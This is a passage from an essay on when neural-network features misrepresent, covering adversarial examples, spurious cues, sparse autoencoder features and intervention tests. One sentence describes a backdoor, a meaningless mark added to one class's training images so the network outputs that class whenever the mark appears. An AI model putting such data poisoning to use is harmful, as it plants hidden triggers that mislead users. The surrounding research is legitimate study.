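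Nakkiran made another objection that bears directly on the disjunction problem. He thinks the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the ordinary data. For example, a function could equal the outline feature on every real photograph and have the opposite value on certain altered ones. It would count as useful and non-robust, even though it picks out no new pattern in photographs of horses. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows some artificial combinations, but argue that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on ordinary photographs. So the experiment supports the tracking reading better than the definition does.

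### Do other kinds of training use the same patterns?

A pattern can help a network assign labels without being much use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images of one class so that the network learns to output that class whenever it sees the mark. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training.

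Li and colleagues used four training methods. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise from pictures. They constructed images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, trained networks on them by each method, and then trained a linear probe to predict the class from the activations. They divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy it reached when the network had learned from ordinary images.

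On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The ratios were much closer, at 0.854 and 0.823, when Li and colleagues calculated them from the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for training on labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

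This result weakens the tracking reading but doesn't refute it. The images came from a procedure that extracted whatever a label-trained network used, so they may have favoured that kind of training. Li and colleagues partly answer this concern by reporting that non-robust features from the other three methods didn't carry over either. But a texture can go with horses in photographs without helping a network fill in missing patches. Their experiment also differs from the relabelling experiment and doesn't explain its result. Still, their experiment makes it less likely that the horse unit tracks some general property of horses that people have overlooked.

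Li and colleagues also questioned Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, one such network classified only 12.4% of the attacked images correctly. Fragility can therefore come from the way a network learns as well as from the patterns in its training images.

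### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner thinks that the debate overlooks the possibility that a pattern may be an artefact, rather than a property of horses or random noise. He describes an artefact as a systematic pattern that arises from an interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The drop is regular, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed, but anyone who concludes that the horn itself has changed its note is mistaken.

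Buckner's closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps, the sum of the waves overshoots just beside the jump. Adding more waves pushes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is misleading about the signal's height. He notes that an engineer who wants to time a heartbeat might welcome it, while one who needs the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

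If the horse unit responds to an artefact, its activation can predict horses in ordinary photographs without matching any property that horses have independently of the network's processing. On the tracking reading, the unit could still be correctly registering the artefact. But whether an overshoot is an error depends on what we use it to measure, so calling the pattern an artefact doesn't settle the unit's content. We would first have to say what the unit is for, as in teleosemantics.

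Buckner allows that some non-robust features may be real patterns that people can't perceive, rather than artefacts. He compares them to colours in a bird's plumage that are obvious to animals with four kinds of colour receptor but invisible to most of us. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he proposes triangulation, a method from sociology. If many different training methods independently find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. The later experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to such a test, and the non-robust features mostly failed it.

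Buckner also wants a classification of non-robust features, and starts from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). One of Goh's types, the "containment", mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner compares containments to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Like "horse or cow at night", "grue" fits all the cases so far but groups things that don't belong together. Since a simpler feature would always predict at least as well as a containment, Buckner thinks we may treat containments as unwanted artefacts.

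### What people see in adversarial images

Testing people could be another method in this kind of triangulation. If human vision responded to the same patterns, the patterns would be less likely to be accidents of network training.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested 48 strange designs that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. Participants saw each design with two labels and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still did better than chance.

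That last figure is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a participant could count as better than chance by agreeing with the network on two of the 48 designs. Average agreement was about 10%, against a chance level of 2%. In their own experiment, which used ten of the designs with four labels for each, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random. Agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the chance level of 25%, when the wrong labels shared a feature with the design, such as an orange curve that could belong to a volcano or a table lamp. Most participants were probably making sensible guesses from colours and simple shapes.

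These designs also differ from the altered cow, which looks like an ordinary photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and noted that some perturbations are too small for a screen to display. They suggest that people's failure to see such changes may reflect the limits of human eyesight and reveal little about how people classify objects. They also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier that must choose a label cannot express the difference. An output of "horse" may therefore mean only that the image matches "horse" better than the other labels, and the unit could reflect that comparison without representing a horse as present.

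Experiments have found that perturbations made to fool networks also affect people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people images very briefly and found that the perturbations lowered their accuracy. As a control, they used the same perturbations turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. In one experiment, they showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph was of something else. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. People chose the first version slightly more often than chance. The estimated bias was between 0.05 and 0.07, and a reliable bias remained when the researchers made only very small changes.

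This is evidence that some perturbations contain something that human vision also responds to. It is weaker evidence for patterns that only machines can use, because the people may have responded to faint traces of ordinary features. Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks that rely more on shape agree more with people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports features that people can recognise in perturbations from ordinary attacks. Goh's leaked robust features would fit both findings.

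Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks that resist small perturbations draw the same boundaries between classes as people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

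The near-chance figure understates how well robust classifiers agree with people. The two classifiers always disagree about a picture, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all the classifiers has to be 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Removing a network's sensitivity to tiny changes therefore doesn't ensure that its "horse" category covers the same things as ours, so a unit that doesn't respond to the altered cow might still represent something other than "horse".

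### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store features. A layer can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers slightly along others.

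Suppose the horse feature is a direction that overlaps by 0.05 with each of 1,000 other features, such as those for bricks, leaves and wire. An ordinary photograph activates only a few of these, so the interference is small. An attacker can raise the activation of all 1,000 by 0.2 each. Each change is small, but together they add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 to the horse feature's activation. The feature then fires strongly, even though the attacker has added nothing specific to horses to the image.

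*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that attacks can exploit this arrangement in small artificial networks and in vision transformers, a common design for image networks. Correlations in the training data and how rarely each feature occurs affect how the directions overlap. These overlaps help predict which classes are easy to attack and when an attack will transfer to another network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

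Interference could explain transfer without a hidden texture of horses, because networks trained on similar data may arrange their features in similar ways and so share the same weak points. It also favours the error reading, because the horse feature would be firing on the combined spillover from bricks, leaves and wire. But the first paper relies mainly on simplified models and claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Interference may also be compatible with the results of Ilyas and colleagues. If properties that often occur together have overlapping directions, an attack on the horse feature might raise features for grass and fences, which do help to predict horses.

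### What the theories imply about the altered cow

Under the crude causal theory, there is no error however the perturbation works, because the altered photograph reliably makes the horse unit fire and so falls under the unit's content. If content is instead whatever correlates most strongly with the unit's firing, the verdict depends on which images we count. In ordinary photographs, a texture and the horses that have it may occur together so often that neither correlates clearly better. Once we include altered photographs, the texture correlates better, because the unit fires on it with or without a horse. Dretske's appeal to a learning period implies an error only if we have some reason to choose "horse" over the texture as the unit's content, since the texture was also present throughout training.

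On Millikan's theory, the unit misrepresents the altered cow in every case. A texture that predicts horses explains how the unit usually succeeded, but the downstream system needed the horse label, not the texture. Shea's theory probably gives the same result, for the same reason it favours "horse" over the outline.

The experiments matter most under Neander's theory. If training shaped the earlier layers to respond to a texture that predicts horses, the texture can be part of the unit's content, and the unit represents the altered cow correctly. If the perturbation works through interference, or is one of Nakkiran's, the earlier layers have probably responded to something it is not their function to detect, and the unit misrepresents the cow. Nakkiran's black and white images are a harder case, because the fragility there developed as training rewarded the network for matching wrong labels.

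On Fodor's theory, it is hard to count the unit's response to the altered photograph as an error. By his conditions, the unit represents membership of a set of pixel arrays, and the photograph belongs to that set. If we exclude pixels and consider only the horse and the texture, neither one's link to the unit seems to depend on the other's. Horses could still activate the unit by their outline if the texture lost its effect, as it might after adversarial training, and the texture would still activate the unit if horses came to look different. The unit would then have no content, so it could not misrepresent the altered cow.

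A researcher who has the altered photograph could therefore test which reading fits it better. The tracking reading gains support if the same perturbation also activates horse units in networks trained separately and by other methods, and if a new network can learn to recognise ordinary horses from such perturbations alone. The error reading gains support if the perturbation affects only one network and a new network can learn nothing about horses from it, or if the activation is the sum of many small contributions from features unrelated to horses. The evidence so far supports the tracking reading for some perturbations and the error reading for others. Even if a texture passed every test, Millikan and Neander would still disagree about whether the unit was wrong.

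## Is a feature that fires on a spurious cue in error?

A classifier can also label an ordinary photograph "horse" for the wrong reason, by relying on a spurious cue. This is a property that went with a label in the training data but is not what the label names, like grass in pictures of cows. In the best-known example, the cue is a small copyright tag on pictures of horses.

### The photographer's tag

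*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older, non-neural system that summarises local patterns of light and dark in several areas of a picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two seemed about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

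To find out what these scores depended on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the pixels. A heatmap shows which pixels received the largest shares. For the neural network, these pixels were on the horse and rider, but for the Fisher vector model they were often in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there, which nobody noticed for almost a decade.

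The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph and added it to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow:

| Picture | Does the Fisher vector model detect a horse? |
|---|---|
| Horse, with the tag | Yes |
| Same horse, without the tag | No |
| Sports car, without the tag | No |
| Same car, with the tag | Yes |

Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's answer. But the researchers sorted the network's heatmaps into clusters and found that it recognised aeroplanes partly by another spurious cue, the padding at the borders of the pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the others were padded, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

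The classifier is wrong to answer "horse" for the sports car. That output stands for horses rather than the tag, because its name comes from the benchmark and training compared it with the benchmark's labels. The part of the model that responds to the tag, if it represents anything, represents the tag correctly, since the tag is present in both the horse image and the car image. The mistake comes later, when the classifier treats the tag as strong evidence of a horse. Baker and colleagues would call this misuse.

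A model can have the same fault even when its answers are correct. The model was right about the tagged horse, but it would have given the same answer for a tagged car. Relying on the tag raised the model's score because the tag appeared on horse pictures and the test pictures came from the same collection.

Suppose the horse unit in a neural network receives signals from an outline detector and a tag detector, and fires when either is active, so it fires on the tagged car. On Millikan's theory this is an error, because the later layers perform their function only when a horse is present. On Neander's theory the tag may be part of the unit's content, because training shaped the earlier layers to respond to it. If every tagged training picture showed a horse, the training history fits "horse" and "horse or tag" equally well, which is the problem of functional indeterminacy again.

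### Textures and written names

The tag is unrelated to horses outside the benchmark, but many other cues are related to them. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, lists four kinds of feature that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes: features that define the class, such as shape; cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; reliable cues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters; and spurious features, such as a background that happens to go with sweaters in one dataset.

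Freiesleben cites work from 2018 by Geirhos and colleagues, and a later review, for the claim that image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. When they do use shape, they more often use the shape of a small part than that of the whole object. A horse unit in such a network might fire on a sofa covered in horsehide but not on a horse's silhouette.

The tracking reading is more plausible for the sofa than for the tagged car. Horses have horse-like coats in almost every setting, so the content "horse-like coat", unlike "copyright tag", explains why the unit is useful on new photographs. Freiesleben blames how the network weighs its evidence. On his view, even if a panda's fur resembles a gibbon's in texture, the animal's shape should count for more. A texture unit can then be correct even when the network misclassifies the image.

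*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Suppose such a unit fires on a photograph of an empty stable with "HORSES" painted on the door. The unit is wrong if its content is that a horse is present, but right if its content is that the picture has something to do with horses. The wider content explains why one unit came to respond to both the animal and the word, since CLIP learned from captions and a caption for this photograph might well mention horses. But even if the unit has the wider content, someone who uses CLIP to count animals will overcount the horses in this photograph.

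Language models contain similar features. Anthropic reports using a sparse autoencoder to find features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to images of a person or place as well as to its name in many languages.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, the second network that researchers train to break activation vectors into simpler parts, has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the rebuilt vector is

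b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction in the model's activation space and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training minimises

(distance between the original and rebuilt vectors)² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The second term is a charge for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. The researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.

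Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

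The direction d belongs to the language model's activation space, but the encoder, which is not part of the language model, calculates the strength f. An off-target firing may therefore be an error in the encoder.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Interpretability researchers use "specificity" for how often the labelled property is present when a feature fires, and "sensitivity" for how often the feature fires when the property is present. Other machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. Statisticians use "specificity" for how often a detector doesn't fire when the property is absent. By the interpretability researchers' definitions, the horse unit has a specificity of 0.89 and a sensitivity of 1 on the test set of 1,000 photographs. If only horse pictures have the copyright tag, a detector that responded only to the tag would have a specificity of 1 for "horse"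 and a sensitivity of about 0.2 on the same set. Perfect specificity on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a feature represents what its label names.

One of Templeton and colleagues' features fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure its specificity, they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the passages behind about 1,000 of its activations matched the label. The passages with the strongest activations all matched closely. Those with weaker activations included mentions of similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

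The weak activations are far more common. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations and notes that the median activation is rated "irrelevant" to the bridge. A commenter replies that strength should count, because removing weak activations affects the model's predictions less than removing strong ones.

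A feature's specificity depends heavily on whether its firings are weighted by strength. Suppose that a feature fires 1,000 times. The label fits the 80 strongest activations, which have an average strength of 10, and none of the other 920, which average 0.5. Specificity is 8% if every firing counts equally, and 800 / (800 + 460), or 63%, if firings are weighted by strength. Someone who wants to use a "code error" feature as an alarm has to choose a threshold. According to the blog post, a low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one misses some errors.

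Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires passages that have the property whether or not they activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do this without a label:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature.
2. They asked a language model to write 10 new passages like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
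3. They counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

They applied this to an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested scored well, but of the 1,347 easiest to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether unsuitable passages had caused the failures, they asked people to compare 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. People judged 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from those that had activated the feature, compared with 83% of a further set that had also activated it. Autoencoders with more features had lower sensitivity on average.

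Because the method uses no label, a bad label can't explain these failures. They could still have a tracking reading, on which the feature registers a narrower property than people notice. A "watermelon" feature might respond only to watermelon in lists of food. A feature can also miss something without misrepresenting it, if we treat inactivity as the default condition and activity as what needs explaining, as Templeton and colleagues do. On that approach, a horse feature that stays inactive when a horse is present hasn't represented the absence of horses.

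### When one feature absorbs another

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B handles the first letters of words and found one cause of low sensitivity that lies in the autoencoder. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the language model can identify the word's first letter.

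Another feature, 1085, fires on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction partly aligns with that of a probe for "starts with S". The alignment is only about a fifth as close as that of 6510, but 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed 1085, the model's tendency to answer "S" fell sharply. Removing everything in 1085 except its S component had no significant effect. The model's activations did contain the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had assigned it to the feature for "short".

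They call this absorption, and the penalty on active features explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the autoencoder uses one feature for each, the word "short" activates both, and the penalty is 2λ. If it uses a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions, the penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ, because the sum has length √2. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, and the general "starts with S" feature ends up not firing on "short".

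Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the learned version of the more general feature stopped firing exactly when the more specific one fired. The researchers also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

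The language model recognises the S in "short" even though feature 6510 doesn't fire on it, so the missed firing is not an error by the model. The number of apparent errors also depends on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Autoencoders that allowed few active features tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many tended to learn ones with low precision and high recall. A researcher could therefore replace off-target firings with missed ones by allowing fewer active features, without changing the language model's weights.

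### Four explanations of an off-target firing

Suppose a network really has a horse feature, and the feature fires on something that isn't a horse. One explanation is that the feature represents horses and the firing is an error. If so, the feature should misfire on things that are hard to tell from horses, and it should do so less often as the evidence improves, for example in better light. Later layers should treat these misfirings just like firings on real horses.

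A second explanation is that the feature detects a wider property than its label describes, such as a large four-legged outline. If so, it should also fire on a deer or a wooden model, even when the picture clearly shows what they are. Later layers should use the firing as evidence of an outline and use other features to identify the animal.

The feature may instead have several unrelated contents. Freiesleben discusses a unit for which researchers generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. People saw cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them. If a feature has several contents, its firings should fall into separate groups with nothing in between, and later layers should use other active units to tell the groups apart and respond differently to each. But contents that seem unrelated can have a connection that isn't obvious. A unit that responds both when a gas gets warmer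 and when two gases mix may seem to have two contents to someone who doesn't know that both processes increase entropy.

The fourth explanation is interference from other features whose directions overlap with this one. On ordinary inputs, firings caused by interference should mostly be weak. They should also have little effect on the output, because training discourages later layers from relying on noise. The inputs that produce these firings should have little in common except that they activate many of the overlapping features.

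We can compare these predictions using the Golden Gate feature's weak firings. The examples illustrate what we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Where the weak firings should occur | What the later layers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the content is the Golden Gate Bridge | Passages easily mistaken for descriptions of it, such as a red bridge with no name | Make "San Francisco" more likely, even when the bridge is elsewhere |
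| Wider property: landmarks in general | Landmarks everywhere, including ones clearly named | Make words about visiting and sightseeing more likely |
| Unrelated contents | Two or more separate topics, such as the bridge and a type of pasta | Make different words more likely for each topic |
| Interference | Passages with no common topic | Very little |

The other bridges and monuments that activate the feature resemble one another, which counts against the view that these firings represent unrelated things. Error is also unlikely to explain a firing on a monument that the passage clearly names. The feature might instead represent a wider property, but "landmarks in general" doesn't explain why the Golden Gate Bridge activates it so much more strongly than the others do. A property that comes in degrees, such as how closely a passage is connected with the Golden Gate Bridge, is a better candidate.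 A weak activation for another bridge would then accurately represent a weak connection.

The large number of activations rated "irrelevant" is harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus compared each passage with the label, so a low rating shows that the label doesn't fit, but not whether another label would. If the commenter is right that removing weak activations affects the model's predictions, interference can't explain all of these activations. Different activations of the same feature may well have different explanations.

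The tag doesn't fit neatly into any one row. The imagined horse unit that also responds to the tag has two separate groups of firings, horses and tagged pictures, with nothing in between, as we would expect if it had two unrelated contents. But both groups have the same effect on the later layers, which make "horse" more likely in either case, as we would expect if the unit were mistaking tags for horses. Calling it a mistake is better if we want to explain the output, because nothing in the later layers distinguishes a tag from a horse, though the tag detector that feeds into the unit is still correct.

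### Is the researcher's label at fault?

Training doesn't specify that a hidden unit should detect horses. If a unit labelled "horse" also fires on cows at night, perhaps the researcher should correct the label rather than count the firing as the network's error. This argument is reasonably strong for features that researchers find and name after training, but it doesn't work for the output "horse", because the training labels set the standard for that output.

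Some labels rest on weak evidence. Freiesleben examines network dissection, a method from 2017 that compares the part of a picture where a unit is most active with the part where people see an object. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Its developers accepted a label if the score was above 0.04, and even their best examples reached only about 0.3. When a label scores as low as 0.04, an off-target firing is better evidence of a poor label than of an error by the unit. Freiesleben proposes a stricter standard, which requires a unit both to respond to instances of a concept and to play the concept's role in the network's predictions.

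A wider label can be an improvement, even if it looks like the kind of disjunction that philosophers distrust. "Horse or copyright tag" correctly predicts that adding the tag to a picture of a car will make the Fisher vector model detect a horse, which the label "horse" does not predict. To test a wider label fairly, researchers should choose it using some of the firings and then check it on new inputs. If it predicts the new firings better than the old label does, the error was in the old label.

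A wider label can stop explaining anything if it becomes too broad or too closely fitted to the unit. If we relabel the horse unit "photograph", the label is correct every time the unit fires, so specificity rises from 0.89 to 1. But the unit does not fire on 550 of the 1,000 photographs, and the mutual information between its firing and the label falls to zero because the label applies to everything. The label "whatever makes this unit fire" is too closely fitted. It has perfect specificity and sensitivity and carries the full 0.99 bits, but we cannot use it to predict anything about a new photograph until we run the network on it.

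*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the same danger for whole sets of features. An autoencoder with enough features could learn a separate one for each item in its data. Every label would be exact, but the set would explain nothing. In another of the essay's examples, a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with too many features might learn one for each of the nine combinations. Labels such as "red circle" would be accurate, but they would hide how the model combines colour with shape.

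Choosing a simple, natural concept as the label doesn't fully solve the problem. In the essay's example, "dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of many breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler. The essay proposes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. It reports features in a small language model that seemed to register whether a noun was singular or plural, although the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A researcher who labelled these features from those passages would count their ordinary activations on other nouns as errors.

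We can also decide how wide a label should be by looking at how later layers use the activation. If they use the horse unit's activation in the same way for every large four-legged outline, and depend on other features to distinguish the animals, the label "outline" explains something that "horse" doesn't. If they produce the answer "horse" directly from the activation, the wider label may still predict when the unit fires, but it doesn't explain why the network gives that answer.

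Some features may have no good label that describes something in the input. The essay's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a clear role inside the program but corresponds to nothing in the input. If a network contained such a feature, a researcher who labelled it from the inputs that activate it would find many firings that don't fit the label, and none of them would have to be errors.

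## Can changing an activation show that it misrepresents?

The way later layers use a feature is evidence of what it represents, and researchers can study that use directly by overwriting the activation. If the horse unit's firing leads a network to call a cow at night a horse, then switching the unit off should correct the output. Harding develops tests of this kind from three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

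1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task;
3. an activation vector can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these criteria as components that different theories of representation can share, not as a complete theory. Harding includes the third criterion because we attribute representations to a network to explain its failures as well as its successes.

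### Harding's tests

The test for information is whether a probe succeeds, which means that its average loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold. A low loss guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information about the property.

Use is harder to test, because researchers can follow every multiplication in the later layers without learning how those layers interpret an activation. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. A probe qualifies only if it is successful and plausibly models how those layers might interpret the activations. For example, researchers might require the probe to be linear and the smallest of its type that does equally well. In the definitions below, h is the activation vector, a(h) is the vector after an intervention, and g(h) is the set of probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of the property.

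- The ablate condition: every qualifying probe becomes less certain about the property. In symbols, H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- The modify condition: every qualifying probe's prediction moves closer to some chosen probabilities q. In symbols, D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from q.
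- The control condition: probes for all other properties make almost the same predictions as before.

An "ablate" intervention must meet the ablate and control conditions, and a "modify" intervention the modify and control conditions. A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the truth. Harding's definitions say that the network uses the information on a given input if an ablate intervention makes the output worse in an expected way, and that the activation misrepresents the property if a correct intervention makes the output better in an expected way.

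The words "in an expected way" exclude accidental effects. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50%. If the model switched to "was", its output might be worse, but the change would be unrelated to grammatical number.

The tests can separate explanations that the output alone can't. In Harding's imagined case, BERT classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. It might have represented "waltzes" as a verb, or it might have mishandled "across the room". A researcher can change the activation so that the probes predict "noun" instead of "verb" for "waltzes". The probability of "grammatical" must then rise if the first explanation is right, but should change little if only the second is.

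### Switching off the horse unit

Suppose the horse unit has an activation of 8.2 for the cow at night. The network multiplies this by a weight of 0.52 and adds the product to the log-odds of "horse", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "horse" to the probability of everything else. The rest of the network contributes −2.2, so the total is about 2.06, which gives "horse" a probability of 0.89. If a researcher sets the unit to 0, the total is −2.2 and the probability falls to 0.10. The loss on the photograph falls from 2.2 to 0.1, so the output is much better.

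If the rest of the network contributes the same amount for a photograph of a real horse as for the cow, setting the unit to 0 also lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.89 to 0.10 for that photograph, and the network fails to recognize the horse. The network therefore uses the unit, and the unit's firing on the cow explains why the network mistook the cow for a horse.

Researchers usually call setting a unit to 0 ablation, but here it isn't an ablate intervention in Harding's sense. In the test set of 1,000 photographs, a probe can assign a probability of 89% to a horse when the unit fires and a probability near 0 when it doesn't. Switching the unit off therefore makes the probe's output more certain. Ablating the information would require an intermediate activation that makes the output less certain than before, for example one that lowers the probability of a horse to 70%. For the cow,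 switching the unit off moves the probe's output towards the truth, so it might be a correct intervention.

The difficulty lies in the control condition. If a large four-legged outline appears in exactly the 450 photographs that make the unit fire, a second probe can read the outline from the unit. Before the intervention, this probe correctly indicates an outline. Afterwards it indicates none, although the cow still has one. The researcher has corrected the information about horses but made the information about outlines false, and either change could have improved the output. On the tracking reading, the later layers were giving an accurate signal too much weight, so removing the signal would also stop them from producing the answer "horse".

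Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the other. Harding suggests that in some of these cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. The researcher can't avoid this problem when the activation is a single number. But if the layer also encodes the outline in a separate direction, the researcher could correct the horse information and leave the outline unchanged. If the output then changed to "cow", the error reading would explain the failure better. If it stayed "horse", the later layers would probably be relying on the outline.

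### Who decides what counts as a repair?

Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and lets the researcher choose the task. This avoids the question of whether a network has a task independent of anyone's interpretation. But the researcher's choice then affects which activations are errors. Switching off the horse unit improves the output for the cow if the task is to name the animal, but makes it worse if the output "horse" is meant to warn drivers of large animals.

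The researcher also chooses the property. If the property is "horse or cow at night", its true value for this photograph is "yes", and a probe already reads "yes" from the activation. There is nothing to correct, so the test finds no misrepresentation. Harding's test doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because it starts from a proposed content and checks whether getting that content wrong would explain a bad output. Harding acknowledges that the criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate.

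The test can still help rule out explanations. If switching off the horse unit doesn't change the output, the unit's firing probably didn't cause the mistake, whatever the unit represents. But other parts of the network may compensate for the change. An intervention can also push the activations far outside their usual range and produce strange behaviour that reveals little about normal runs. Harding suggests looking at how an intervention affects each later layer in turn, and comparing its effects with those of random changes of the same size.

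Many experiments avoid probes by copying in the activation from another input. A researcher might replace the horse unit's activation for the cow at night with its activation for a cow in daylight. But this assumes that the network represented the daylight cow correctly, which is the kind of thing the experiment was supposed to test. As Harding points out, copying an activation shows what the network does when it represents one input as it represented another, which isn't necessarily what it would do if it represented the first input correctly.

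One way to remove information about a property from an activation is to train a linear probe for the property, delete whatever the probe relied on, and repeat until no linear probe works. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so whether the information is gone depends on which probes we accept as models of the later layers.

### Simple and exact circuits

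Researchers can also test whether a network follows a whole procedure, rather than testing one activation. In the matching game, the procedure is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then check whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues use the idea of causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a network to follow such a procedure. Researchers match each step with a part of the network and specify which activations count as which result. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the procedure and the network always have corresponding effects.

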